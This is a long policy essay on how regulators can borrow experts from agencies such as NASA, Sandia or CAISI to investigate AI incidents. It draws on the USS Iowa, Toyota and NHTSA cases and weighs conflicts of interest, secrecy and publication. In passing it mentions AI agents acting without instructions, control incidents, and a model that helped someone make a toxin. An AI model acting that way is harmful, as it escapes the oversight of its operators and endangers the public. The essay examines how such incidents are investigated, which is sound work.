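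In small-scale experiments with real propellant, Sandia found a hazard that nobody had recognised. To bring each bag to the right weight, the Navy added a layer of pellets lying on their sides. If this layer contained only a few pellets, a hard blow could break them, and the hot fragments could ignite the black powder in the next bag.

Sandia wanted a full-scale test. Captain Joseph Miceli, who led the Navy's technical team, refused until Sandia's project leader, Richard Schwoebel, took the matter to the Senate Armed Services Committee, whose chairman, Sam Nunn, wrote to the Navy. On 24 May 1990, in the 18th test, the powder bags exploded and destroyed the apparatus. The Navy stopped firing its 16-inch guns and reopened the investigation. Nunn thought the GAO's finding would "essentially eviscerate" the Navy's conclusion, according to the Los Angeles Times article *GAO's Report to Senate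 Fails to Back Iowa Blast Theory*.

By August 1991 Sandia could estimate the risk that ramming a charge too far would ignite it. If a crew took five bags at random from the Iowa's powder, there was a 16.6 per cent chance that the charge would include a sensitive bag in a dangerous position. Ramming such a charge too far at 14 feet per second had an 8.7 per cent chance of igniting it. Multiplying the two gives 1.44 per cent, or about one in 70, but the tests were uncertain enough that the true figure could have been as high as one in 16.

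A probability of one in 70 does not make an accident implausible, because the alternative was a murder for which Sandia had found no explicit physical evidence. But an accident was not proven, since Sandia could not establish how fast the rammer had moved and called a high-speed overram only a possible cause.

The Navy never fully accepted Sandia's explanation. It put Miceli in charge of the second investigation, despite objections that he had been heavily involved in the first and commanded the centre that stored and prepared the powder. In July 1991 he again reported that he could find no accidental cause. On 17 October Admiral Frank Kelso, the head of the Navy, agreed that no plausible accidental cause had emerged, but he withdrew the accusation. He said the Navy had no evidence that anyone had caused the explosion intentionally and no "clear and convincing proof" against Hartwig. Deseret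 News' *Navy’s apology pleases father of gunner blamed in ship blast* (1991) reported that the admiral who delivered the apology to Hartwig's parents had earlier told them their son was responsible.

Sandia succeeded partly because it could bypass the Navy and appeal to Congress. A team borrowed by NHTSA or the FDA would have no such backing unless Congress took an interest. The Iowa case therefore supports borrowing most strongly when someone other than the agency at fault borrows the experts.

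### How a regulator can influence the result

The regulator can influence a borrowed team without interfering with its tests, for example through the question it asks. If the GAO had asked Sandia only about the residue on the shell, the laboratory might have had no reason to examine the rammer. The GAO asked it to review the Navy's methods, which allowed it to look for other causes. A regulator that had approved an AI medical device could ask its borrowed experts only whether the model met the approved specification, and not whether the specification was safe.

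The regulator also controls the money. Sandia continued after its inconclusive first report because the Senate committee asked it to, and it examined the missing shells during this second phase. A regulator satisfied with an early result could decline to pay for more work without overruling anyone, and the public might never learn which tests the experts had wanted to run.

Announcing the findings gives the regulator a third opportunity to shape what the public learns. NASA reported its doubts about Toyota's throttle, but most people heard Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood's claim that there was no electronic cause. Companies that invite investigators can have similar control. OpenAI, for example, set the scope of METR's work and kept the right to remove non-public details.

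### Laboratories that work with AI companies

A national laboratory may have its own reasons to be lenient. In December 2025 the Department of Energy announced agreements with 24 organisations to take part in the Genesis Mission, its programme for using AI in science. The organisations included Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI, four of the six companies that have agreed to hire outside safety auditors.

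Some of the laboratories' ties to these companies are older. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos that scientists from Lawrence Livermore and Sandia also use. Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Department of Energy responsible for the weapons laboratories, on a filter that detects dangerous questions about nuclear weapons. Lawmakers have discussed moving CAISI to the department, and Transformer listed such connections among the advantages of the move.

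How much these ties matter depends on the incident. A physicist who uses a company's model to write code is a customer and can probably judge an unrelated failure fairly. The people who helped build the nuclear filter would be badly placed to investigate why it let a question through. They should be interviewed because they would have the most relevant knowledge, but they should not lead the investigation.

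The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US nuclear power plants, has had to manage this problem for decades. It hires the Department of Energy's laboratories for technical work, and some of these labs also work for the nuclear industry. Under section 170A of the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress added in 1978, anyone seeking such work must first disclose relationships that could affect their impartiality. The NRC may normally sign the contract only if it finds that a conflict is unlikely or that conditions in the contract will avoid one. If neither is possible, it may still proceed when this is in the country's best interests, but must include conditions that reduce the conflict.

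The NRC's standard clause for commercial contractors bars a company that works for the NRC at a power plant from doing similar work for the plant's owner until a year after the job ends. A laboratory has to review its other work in the same technical area and disclose both existing and proposed projects.

In 2005 Congress made an exception for the department and its laboratories. The NRC may now hire a laboratory despite a conflict of interest that the NRC cannot reduce, as long as it has adequate justification. This is sensible when only one laboratory has the necessary staff or equipment, but it also makes the rules weakest when the regulator has nobody else to ask. An AI regulator would often be in that position because the government has so few AI specialists.

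The regulator could still copy the disclosure rule and the waiting period. Before borrowing a team, it would ask which AI companies had supplied the laboratory with models, computing or research money, and which staff had worked with them. Criminal law already bars federal employees from official work that would affect their own finances, and ethics rules normally keep them off cases involving an employer they left within the past year. But most laboratory staff work for contractors, so the regulator would have to write equivalent rules into the agreement.

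CAISI has a different conflict of interest. Because its testing is voluntary, it could lose access to a developer's next model after a damaging investigation. It might also have to investigate a problem that its own pre-release testing missed. Transformer reported that some lawmakers want to move CAISI out of the Department of Commerce because the department's main mission, economic growth, could conflict with safety.

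### White House influence over CAISSI

The centre's independence from political leaders has become a more urgent concern. In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. He had been a researcher at Anthropic, and Transformer attributed his removal partly to the administration's hostility to that company. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since served as acting director. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of AI models.

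Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information, described a plan in October to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, the commerce secretary had invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official said poor coordination with the Department of Commerce had shown that CAISSI's leaders needed to be closer to decisions about AI.

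In November the Associated Press gave a slightly different account, which ABC News published as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said the administration had asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the White House might alter or suppress the centre's findings to please the technology industry. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

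Others argued that being closer to the president could bring CAISI, a small centre, more prominence and perhaps more money. It has had little influence at a distance from the White House. CAISI apparently tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models only days before the administration restricted their export, but Transformer found that the centre's work had little effect on the decision. Britain's AI Security Institute published an account of the incident in its own tests even though it is close to political leaders. Its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI.

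The formal reporting line may matter less than critics suggest. CAISI lost its director and its freedom to publish while it still reported through the Department of Commerce, so moving it back there would not solve the problem. But influence helps an adviser more than an investigator. A regulator can already act on an investigation, and it needs borrowed experts to provide a finding that people will believe. If CAISSI cleared a company the White House favoured, or blamed Anthropic, and could not publish its evidence, many people would reasonably doubt the result.

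### A defence official and the reporting process

The White House also has a large say in which incidents the government hears about. In mid-October, its AI task force chose Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, to design the reporting process. Hoefer notes that the process would cover breaches, hacks and other incidents, while NIST, the NSA and CISA have set up separate channels for control incidents and near-misses.

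A defence official has some advantages in this role, because the Pentagon has staff with high-level clearances and long experience of cyberattacks. That experience would help because it may be hard at first to tell an agent acting on its own from a foreign attack. But the Pentagon is also a major customer of the AI companies. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, and the office responsible came under Michael the following month. If one of these companies' models failed in military use, he would have an interest in how the government described the incident.

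Companies may also be wary of Michael. The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate* reported that he was prepared to use export controls and other executive powers against companies that did not cooperate with the government. The task force has no statutory authority of its own (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), so that threat could encourage reporting. It could also make companies reluctant to volunteer anything they could plausibly leave out.

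A regulator can ask another agency's laboratory to investigate a failure only if it knows about the failure. If the Pentagon received a report about an AI system in cars and did not pass it on, NHTSA, which has the power to order a recall, might learn of the problem only after a crash. The process should therefore require officials to forward each report promptly to any regulator responsible for the product.

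### Agreements that protect the experts

A regulator can settle many of these problems in its agreement with the lending body, before anyone knows what the investigation will find. If the regulator's own decisions are in question, another body should help write the scope, as the GAO did for the Iowa investigation and a department's inspector general could do for an AI incident. The scope should also let the experts investigate causes that nobody had thought of at the start. If the regulator refuses a request to do so, it should have to give its reasons in writing, and the experts should be free to publish them.

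The experts also need a right to publish. The agreement could give the regulator and the company a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, to check facts and identify legally protected information. After that, the team would release its report even if the regulator disagreed. The lending body should sign the same commitment, because CAISSI's experience shows that an agency's own superiors can stop publication. The regulator should release the full report together with any announcement, so that reporters can compare the two.

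Funding is harder to guarantee. The regulator could commit money for the whole investigation at the start, including a reserve for follow-up tests. But under the Economy Act, any money the lending agency has not spent or committed when the regulator's appropriation expires can no longer be used for the work. An investigation that began in August under a one-year appropriation could lose part of its budget when the fiscal year ends on 30 September. A multi-year appropriation would avoid this.

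None of these terms would stop a president from removing the head of the lending body. Congress could make that harder by writing CAISSI's role into law, as the AI Security and Innovation Act would do, and Transformer wrote that this would give the centre at least some protection from political pressure. A second lending body would also help, because a regulator that could also borrow experts from a national laboratory would depend less on CAISSI.

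Finally, somebody outside the investigation should review it, as the National Academies did for the Toyota study. The reviewers need the evidence as well as the report. Sandia, for example, had to work with a metal band that other laboratories had already cut up and tested. Investigators of an AI incident can easily avoid this problem by giving an untouched copy of the logs to a third party, such as the GAO, before they begin their analysis.

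## Trade secrets and classified information

An agreement can give borrowed experts the right to publish, but it cannot override the law on secrets. The law protects company secrets, such as source code, model weights and training data, because a rival could profit from them. Information is classified when officials believe its release would damage national security. A company can choose to reveal its own secrets, but only the government can declassify information. An incident in which a chatbot helped someone design a nuclear weapon could involve both kinds of secret, since the developer would want to keep its model confidential and the government would want to keep the chatbot's answers from becoming public.

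### How the law protects company secrets

The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose confidential business information they learn through their work, unless another law authorises the disclosure. The penalties include up to a year in prison and the loss of their job, so an official who is unsure whether a passage can be disclosed has a strong personal reason to black it out. The Act covers engineers whom NASA or NIST employs directly. It generally does not cover the contractors' staff at most national laboratories, so a regulator that borrows these staff has to write equivalent duties into the agreement.

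The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request federal records, but it exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Many courts used to apply this exemption only if release was likely to cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). Information now qualifies if the company keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. An AI developer could easily show that its weights, training data and most of its logs meet both conditions.

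Borrowed experts can examine a company's secrets if the regulator has authority to share them. Vehicle safety law lets the Department of Transportation share confidential information with other officials who are helping to carry out that law. The FDA's statute generally forbids agency staff to reveal trade secrets outside their department, except to people working under contract. A company may also object to particular experts, such as those who advise a competitor.

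Leaving the code on the company's premises, as NASA did with Toyota's, protects the company well, but the public may never be able to get evidence that stays there, because FOIA covers only records that an agency has created or obtained. The experts' own notes would still count as federal records.

Borrowed experts can usually tell the regulator everything they find, because the regulator could have demanded the same information itself. Experts from CAISSI might be an exception, because they may already know something important about a model from testing it under a voluntary agreement. If the terms of that agreement prevented them from sharing it, the regulator would have to use its own powers to obtain the information.

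Publishing findings is harder in AI cases than it was in the Toyota case. An engineer can explain, without publishing any code, that a software task failed. But the root cause of an AI incident may lie in how the developer trained the model, which is often what the company most wants to keep secret. OpenAI, for example, removed some training details from the outside report on the Hugging Face attack.

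### The missing parts of the Toyota study

NHTSA blacked out many passages in the two Toyota reports it published in February 2011. The agency said the redactions protected business secrets, but Kane and colleagues argued that some did not. Reporters had not seen the reports before LaHood's press conference, so they could not question him about specific findings. NHTSA released the supporting material gradually over the following months.

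Kane's consultancy then commissioned a statistical firm, Quality Control Systems Corp., to repeat the agencies' analysis of complaints and repairs. *Consumer Complaints and Warranty Repairs in NASA-NHTSA's Toyota Study of Unintended Acceleration* (2011) describes how little information the firm could obtain. The leader of NASA's team did not respond to its calls and emails. When it filed a FOIA request, NASA replied that the source data were "not an Agency record of NASA" and belonged to NHTSA.

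Five months after the reports came out, the agencies could no longer reproduce the exact complaint data behind them. NHTSA made a serious effort to recreate the data, but it had not saved a copy or kept a full list of the complaints it had counted, and its database had since changed. This part of the problem was unrelated to trade secrets.

NHTSA refused to release the warranty records because Toyota wanted to keep them secret. Toyota's lawyer had offered to let the agency publish a random sample of up to 1 per cent, but by July NHTSA had not released even that. LaHood, the transportation secretary, could have published all the records, because the law lets the secretary disclose confidential information after deciding that this is necessary for vehicle safety.

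The records mattered because NASA had relied on the low number of pedal repairs to argue against a double fault in the sensors. Quality Control Systems Corp. noticed that NASA's count included repairs under some codes that NHTSA had never asked Toyota about. If those repairs appeared only because a mechanic had recorded several codes at once, NASA might have missed others. The firm also listed three codes in Toyota's data that were not in NASA's analysis.

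A few missing repairs would not have changed NASA's conclusion, but without the records, nobody outside the government and Toyota could tell how many were missing.

Independent engineers eventually saw Toyota's code through the Bookout lawsuit, under the court's confidentiality rules. A court can therefore compel disclosure of evidence that is unavailable under FOIA, but only if someone has suffered harm, sues and can pay for experts.

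### The case for classified investigations

Investigating some AI incidents requires people who can work with classified information. To judge whether a chatbot's advice on a nuclear weapon would have worked, an investigator has to compare it with real designs. The government treats such designs as secret from the moment they exist, even if a private person worked them out, so an ordinary regulator could not lawfully keep the transcript on its office computers. A weapons laboratory has suitable computers and cleared staff. Several laboratories already test AI models through the TRAINS taskforce.

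Security agencies can also help when nobody knows who, if anyone, directed an AI agent. The NSA may have intelligence about a foreign hacking group that would settle whether the agent acted without instructions. It might be unable to reveal how it knew, but an investigator with a security clearance could at least check the reasoning.

The US government has classified much of its AI testing. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It requires the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack, which is a reasonable argument for involving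 security agencies. After an incident, investigators could use the test results to check whether a model had shown the same ability before release.

Classified findings are hard for a regulator to act on. An official can read one only with a clearance at the right level and a work-related reason to see it, and the regulator may have to show it to others before acting. Before NHTSA orders a recall, for example, it must give the manufacturer the information behind its decision and a chance to respond. It could not share a classified report with a carmaker whose engineers and lawyers had no clearances.

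Secrecy also harms other developers, because they cannot fix a weakness they have not heard about. If OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack only in a classified report to the NSA, Anthropic might not have searched its own records for break-ins. Under the June order, the NSA's director decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers.

The agencies with clearances may also be short of people. The Brennan Center noted that the administration had cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. A regulator that sent an incident to CISA for classified analysis might wait a long time and then be unable to use the answer.

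The administration has kept even some of the rules secret. In August it said it had finalised a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models before release. According to the AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*, only the participating companies would learn the details. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) describes a lawsuit that a non-profit filed on 1 September to obtain the documents. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. A regulator outside the process might investigate a model without knowing whether the government had reviewed it.

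### CAISSI's unpublished assessments

CAISI used to publish much of its work. In June 2026, a week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had directed the centre to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order. According to the Journal's account, as summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, officials were increasingly worried that people could use models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. They expected the centre to keep testing models and sharing results within the government.

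Members of both parties objected. A letter released by Senator Ted Budd's office (2026) on 26 June supported the NSA's role but asked the White House to let CAISSI publish "to the extent possible". Budd, a Republican, pointed out that the centre's reports on security flaws in models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products. In August Khanna (2026), a Democrat, asked the commerce secretary to justify the halt by 1 September. He was also concerned that the centre had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models.

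Congress may have trouble getting answers. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, complained in an October letter that the Department of Commerce had not formally replied to any of her oversight requests in nearly two years (House Science Committee Democrats, *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests*, 2026). The letter was about her requests in general, not CAISSI in particular. In November ABC News still described the centre as having stopped publishing its research.

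Despite the halt, CAISSI and Britain's AI Security Institute published a preliminary assessment in July of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Khanna quoted their finding that its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive cyber operations. This weakens the security argument for withholding everything about American models, because readers learn from the finding that the model is dangerous but not how to use it in an attack. The same would be true of a similar finding about an American model.

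The limits on classification also don't apply to an instruction not to publish. President Obama's 2009 executive order on classification bars officials from classifying information to hide a mistake or avoid embarrassment, and it lets people who hold the information challenge its status. Someone could still request an unclassified assessment under FOIA, and the department would have to cite an exemption to refuse. But a refusal could take years to overturn in court, by which time the model would probably be obsolete. If CAISSI's experts joined an incident investigation, an instruction not to publish could keep their findings from the public even if the findings were unclassified.

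### The strike on a school in Minab

Secrecy does the most harm when the government both uses an AI system and is the only body that can investigate it. During the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, an American strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. US forces were using Maven, an AI-enabled system from the software company Palantir, to help choose targets.

Newsweek (2026) reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Press reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, 2026). These accounts may be compatible, because if the target list was years out of date, the software could have worked as designed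 and still led people to the school. Over-reliance on AI would then describe how officers used the software, which inspecting the code alone would not reveal.

Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played, according to *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (The Next Web, 2026). In the Toyota case, the manufacturer understood the product better than any investigator. Here, the military may have the records of what the model was asked, while the developer has the training data and the expertise, and neither can explain the model's role alone.

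A cleared team from a national laboratory could bring the two together. Someone other than the Pentagon would need to request the team, as the GAO asked Sandia to examine the explosion on the USS Iowa. Anthropic should not lead the team either. According to Gizmodo, the administration declared the company a supply chain risk earlier in 2026 after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful purpose". Each side might therefore want to blame the other.

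Until somebody publishes findings, other armed forces and their suppliers can learn only from anonymously sourced press accounts. The Pentagon may have good reasons to hide how it gathers intelligence, but it has less obvious reason to withhold how old the information about the school was or whether a person checked it before the strike.

### The weaknesses in cryptography

A joint statement by Anthropic and OpenAI on 5 December 2026 is an example of how to publish part of a dangerous finding. It was a disclosure, not an AI incident, because no model had caused harm or exceeded its limits. The companies said that while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they existed long before the models did.

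OpenAI and Anthropic promptly told the US government about the cryptography flaws and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They advised moving faster to the newer post-quantum standards and promised to move their own systems in the first half of 2027, but they named no algorithms. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that neither company will publish its methods. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) adds that they are restricting access to the research.

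An outside body has checked at least some of this. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, 2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency, after a briefing from the US, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. The public therefore doesn't have to rely entirely on two companies that might benefit from seeming to have powerful models.

Investigators of an AI incident could also publish the danger and the remedy while withholding the method. They might report that a model had helped an amateur make a toxin, and that a certain kind of filter would have stopped it, without publishing the conversation. This works especially well for cryptography because replacement standards already exist, and a bank can adopt them without knowing what is wrong with the old ones. But an AI developer who learns only that a rival's training caused dangerous behaviour may need much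 more detail to avoid repeating the mistake.

### Ways to publish more

The most useful remedy is to write two reports, one classified or confidential and one for the public. The GAO already releases public versions of some of its classified reports. US rules require authors to mark the classification of each paragraph, which makes it easier to see what they can release. A team that planned for this from the start could put sensitive details in an annex and keep the dates, causes and recommendations in the main text.

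The public version could mislead, as LaHood's summary of the NASA report did even though much of that report was available. Someone with clearance who did not work on the investigation, perhaps from the GAO or an inspector general's office, should compare the two versions and state publicly whether they support the same conclusions. The public version should also mark each omission and its legal basis. For company secrets, publishing totals or a random sample may be enough. Toyota's offer of 1 per cent of its warranty records would have let outsiders check at least how NASA had chosen the codes.

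Each regulator should also get security clearances for a few staff before an incident occurs. This would cost little compared with a permanent team of AI investigators. A cleared engineer at the FDA could read a laboratory's full report and ask for an unclassified statement specific enough to act on, such as how often a medical chatbot gave dangerous advice in tests. But the engineer could not share the rest with uncleared colleagues, so two or three people might have to judge evidence that nobody else at the agency could check.

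Delayed release suits weaknesses that somebody can fix. Security researchers often give a software company about 90 days to repair a flaw before they publish the details. The regulator could set a similar date for an AI incident and require a written justification for any extension. Without a fixed date, the wait could be far longer than the useful life of any current model. The 2009 order sets a default of ten years when officials cannot name an earlier date for declassification.

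Delay works less well for open-weight models, which anyone can download. A developer can withdraw a model from its own servers but cannot recall downloaded copies, so a working attack may be as dangerous after 90 days as on the first day. In such a case, investigators could release the cause and the remedy on schedule and keep only the attack secret. Whatever release date the regulator chooses, it should keep an exact copy of the data from the start, which NHTSA failed to do with its complaint data.

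## What the regulator still knows afterwards

An investigation can leave a regulator with a report, the tools and data behind it, staff who learned from the work, and better rules. When the team is borrowed, the regulator usually keeps the report but loses much of the rest. The engineers return to their own agency with what they learned, and they take their software and working files too unless the agreement covers these. Even if the regulator keeps the data, it still needs people who can use them when the next product fails.

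In the Toyota study, NHTSA's staff helped read the owners' complaints, but NASA's engineers analyzed the software. The engineers had to leave Toyota's code behind, so their models would have been hard for NHTSA to reuse even if it had received them.

NHTSA's borrowing of experts in the 1980s gives some idea of which findings last. After the Audi inquiry, the Transportation Systems Center studied sudden acceleration in ten makes of car. It spent several months testing how cruise control units responded to changes in temperature, power supply and electrical interference, and its 1989 report described the signs that a driver had pressed the wrong pedal. As the National Academies recount, the test results became irrelevant during the 1990s because engines and cruise controls had changed. But NHTSA was still using the signs of driver error to sort complaints more than 20 years after the report.

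Investigators can also keep using such a method out of habit. The National Academies accepted NHTSA's reasons for blaming many incidents on drivers, but warned that investigators should still ask whether something about the car had led the driver to make the mistake.

### What NHTSA built after 2011

NHTSA acted on most of the National Academies' 2012 advice, but it seems not to have set up a standing panel of outside experts, the proposal most relevant to borrowing.

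| Recommendation | What NHTSA did |
|---|---|
| Take part in setting safety standards for electronics | Trained staff in the main international standard in 2014 and reviewed existing standards with the Volpe Center |
| Convene a standing panel of outside experts | Apparently did not; an internal council coordinated work on electronics |
| Review the skills its defects office needed | Completed a workforce assessment in April 2015 |
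| Make event data recorders common in new cars | Proposed requiring them in 2012, but dropped the plan in 2019 because nearly all new cars had them |
| Expand research on how drivers use vehicle controls | Studied pedal errors and, later, how drivers and automated systems exchange control |
| Plan for the long term | Published a strategic plan for 2016 to 2020 |

In 2012 Congress required NHTSA to set up an internal council. According to NHTSA's *Operations of the Council for Vehicle Electronics, Vehicle Software, and Emerging Technologies* (2017), its 16 members were all senior agency officials, including the director of odometer fraud investigation. They met five or six times a year for 90 to 120 minutes, or at most 12 hours a year. The council chose training topics and commented on research plans, and its charter described it as an advisory and coordinating body. It also covered lightweight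 materials, and one of the achievements it listed was guiding a $1.1 million project to make a carbon-fibre roof pillar.

The same law required NHTSA to create an honours programme for students of engineering, computer science and related subjects. The students worked in several of its offices, and both they and the agency thought the programme went well. But none of them became full-time employees, partly, NHTSA said, because its salaries could not compete with industry's. NHTSA did not say how many software or electronics specialists it had hired by other routes.

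NHTSA set up a research division for the safety of electronic systems. According to the Volpe Center, the division still turned to the center to work out which control systems were most critical and how well existing standards covered them. This kind of borrowing is more promising than a single emergency study, because NHTSA's own researchers collaborated on the final report and could consult the same experts again. However, NHTSA still told Congress in *Electronic Systems Performance in Passenger Motor Vehicles* (2015) that new technology "may necessitate future workforce adjustments" in research, rule-making and defect investigations.

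### What the inspector general found

The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (DOT OIG) has repeatedly audited NHTSA's defects office. Its *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts To Identify and Investigate Vehicle Safety Concerns* (2015) followed General Motors' recall of 8.7 million US vehicles. The vehicles' ignition switches could slip out of position while the car was moving, which shut off the engine and disabled the air bags. The defect was linked to more than 110 deaths.

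In 2007 a Wisconsin state trooper identified the switch as a possible reason the air bags failed in a fatal crash, and he found similar complaints on NHTSA's own website. Two NHTSA employees reviewed his report that year but missed the connection. NHTSA decided against an investigation but planned to keep monitoring the problem. The employee responsible for the monitoring left in 2008 and nobody took over, which suggests that a regulator can also lose knowledge when permanent staff leave.

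These mistakes came before the NASA study, so borrowing did not cause them. But DOT OIG found that in 2015 the office was still poorly equipped to spot defects. One person did the first check of about 330 complaints a day, often spending only seconds on each, and set aside about 90 per cent. Three of the employees who examined air-bag complaints had no training in air bags, and one of them, originally hired to review child seats, had no engineering or automotive background. An office like this might not recognise the pattern of failures that should prompt it to ask for outside experts.

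DOT OIG's *Additional Efforts Are Needed To Ensure NHTSA's Full Implementation of OIG's 2011 Recommendations* (2016) checked whether NHTSA had carried out ten recommendations the auditors made after the Toyota recalls. NHTSA had carried out three properly and applied six inconsistently. For the tenth, it had written a training plan but had not put it into effect. In 2015, NHTSA budgeted about $170 per person for training and related travel, while the NTSB budgeted about $4,500.

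One of the six concerned outside help. NHTSA had adopted a procedure for deciding when investigators needed help from its own test centre or a third party, and investigators had to record their reasons. The auditors examined 16 cases from April 2012 to December 2014 and found no such record in four. That is a modest failing, but NHTSA could have used those records to see which skills it repeatedly had to seek elsewhere.

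By the next major audit, NHTSA's defects office had more staff but was opening slightly fewer investigations. DOT OIG's *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process for Safety* (2023) counted 88 full-time employees in the office's main divisions in 2021, up 63 per cent from 54 in 2016. The office averaged 17 preliminary evaluations and four of the more detailed engineering analyses a year from 2018 to 2021, compared with 18 and five from 2015 to 2017.

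The investigations were also slow. In a sample from 2018 and 2019, 26 of 27 missed NHTSA's own deadlines. Preliminary evaluations had been open for an average of 617 days, against a target of 120, and engineering analyses for 1,001 days, against a target of 365. Some were still open, so the final averages would have been higher. In 22 of 24 cases, the files lacked documents they should have contained, which makes it harder for a new investigator to learn from an old case.

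These figures understate the office's work, because manufacturers often recall a car after informal talks, before NHTSA opens an investigation. NHTSA oversaw 966 recalls in 2019. The staff totals do not separate software engineers from other staff. In 2016 NHTSA reorganised the office so that each division covered particular manufacturers instead of vehicle systems. Investigators could get to know one company's products well, but a software problem shared by several companies might now fall to several teams.

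### Investigating driving software

NHTSA investigates driver-assistance and driverless systems, but it has relied heavily on crash records and the companies' explanations. In August 2021, it began investigating Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while the driver is supposed to pay attention. Teslas using such features had hit vehicles at emergency scenes in 11 crashes since 2018. The preliminary evaluation lasted about 300 days and the engineering analysis almost 690, both far longer than the targets.

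NHTSA used its vehicle test centre and asked 12 other carmakers for information about their systems. It did not publish how many staff worked on the case, and no team as large as NASA's appears to have taken part. In October 2021 it appointed Missy Cummings, an expert in human factors and automation from Duke University, as a senior safety adviser, but she had returned to academia by early 2023.

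NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes and concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive, given how freely they could use it. Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 and sent them a software update with more warnings. NHTSA closed the case the following April but immediately opened another to examine whether the update was adequate, partly because cars that had received it were still crashing.

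This investigation identified a design problem without outside engineers, but it mainly examined how drivers behaved and how the system supervised them. It did not explain why the driving software failed to recognise particular obstacles, which would be closer to finding the root cause of a failure in an AI model.

The investigation of the robotaxi company Cruise was a harder test because there was no driver to study. On 2 October 2023, another car struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise vehicle, which hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. NHTSA opened an investigation two weeks later, and in November Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how the software responded after a collision.

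The main public account of the technical cause came from Exponent, an engineering firm working for Cruise that Toyota's lawyers had also used. Exponent found that the software had mistaken the impact for a side collision, so the car pulled over instead of staying still. NHTSA obtained a recall quickly but had not produced that explanation independently. Cruise's first written reports to the agency had also left out the fact that the car had dragged a pedestrian, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty for the omissions.

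NHTSA could enforce accurate reporting because its 2021 order requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance. These reports give the agency a record that does not depend on any one investigator's memory. Foley & Lardner note that NHTSA amended the order in 2025 but kept the reporting requirement.

The agency has since lost many of the people who might use those reports. In February 2025 the Trump administration dismissed around 30 of the agency's roughly 800 employees, including some from the small office that worked on automated driving. By the middle of that year, voluntary departures had brought the loss to more than a quarter of the staff. NHTSA has continued to open cases, including one in October 2025 covering about 2.9 million Teslas, after reports that their driving software had run red lights and broken other traffic rules.

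In its latest report to Congress on automated driving, NHTSA (2026) described research on simulation, failing sensors and an independent device for recording trips. It was also finishing what it called "introductory" research into the AI used in driving systems, 15 years after the Toyota study. The report gave no staffing figures. DOT OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) listed no audits of NHTSA from October 2025 to March 2026, so there was no new independent account in that period of how the departures had affected NHTSA's investigations.

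### Whether borrowing delayed or prompted new expertise

NASA's help may have let NHTSA put off building its own capacity. Once NASA had answered Congress's question, NHTSA would have had less reason to spend scarce money on software engineers. NHTSA did not complete the workforce assessment that DOT OIG recommended in 2011 until 2015, and it left the training plan largely unimplemented.

On the other reading, the Toyota investigation prompted NHTSA to build capacity it would not otherwise have had. The council, the honours programme and much of the electronics research followed within a few years, and the council's first charter required it to review progress on the National Academies' recommendations. Without the NASA study, Congress might have taken less interest in the electronics.

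The timing supports the second reading more strongly for research than for investigations. The rise from 54 to 88 employees came after the General Motors scandal, in which no borrowed team played a comparable part. This suggests that a public failure leads an agency to hire whether or not it borrows anyone. A simpler explanation for the shortage of specialists is that NHTSA tried to recruit young engineers but could not pay them enough.

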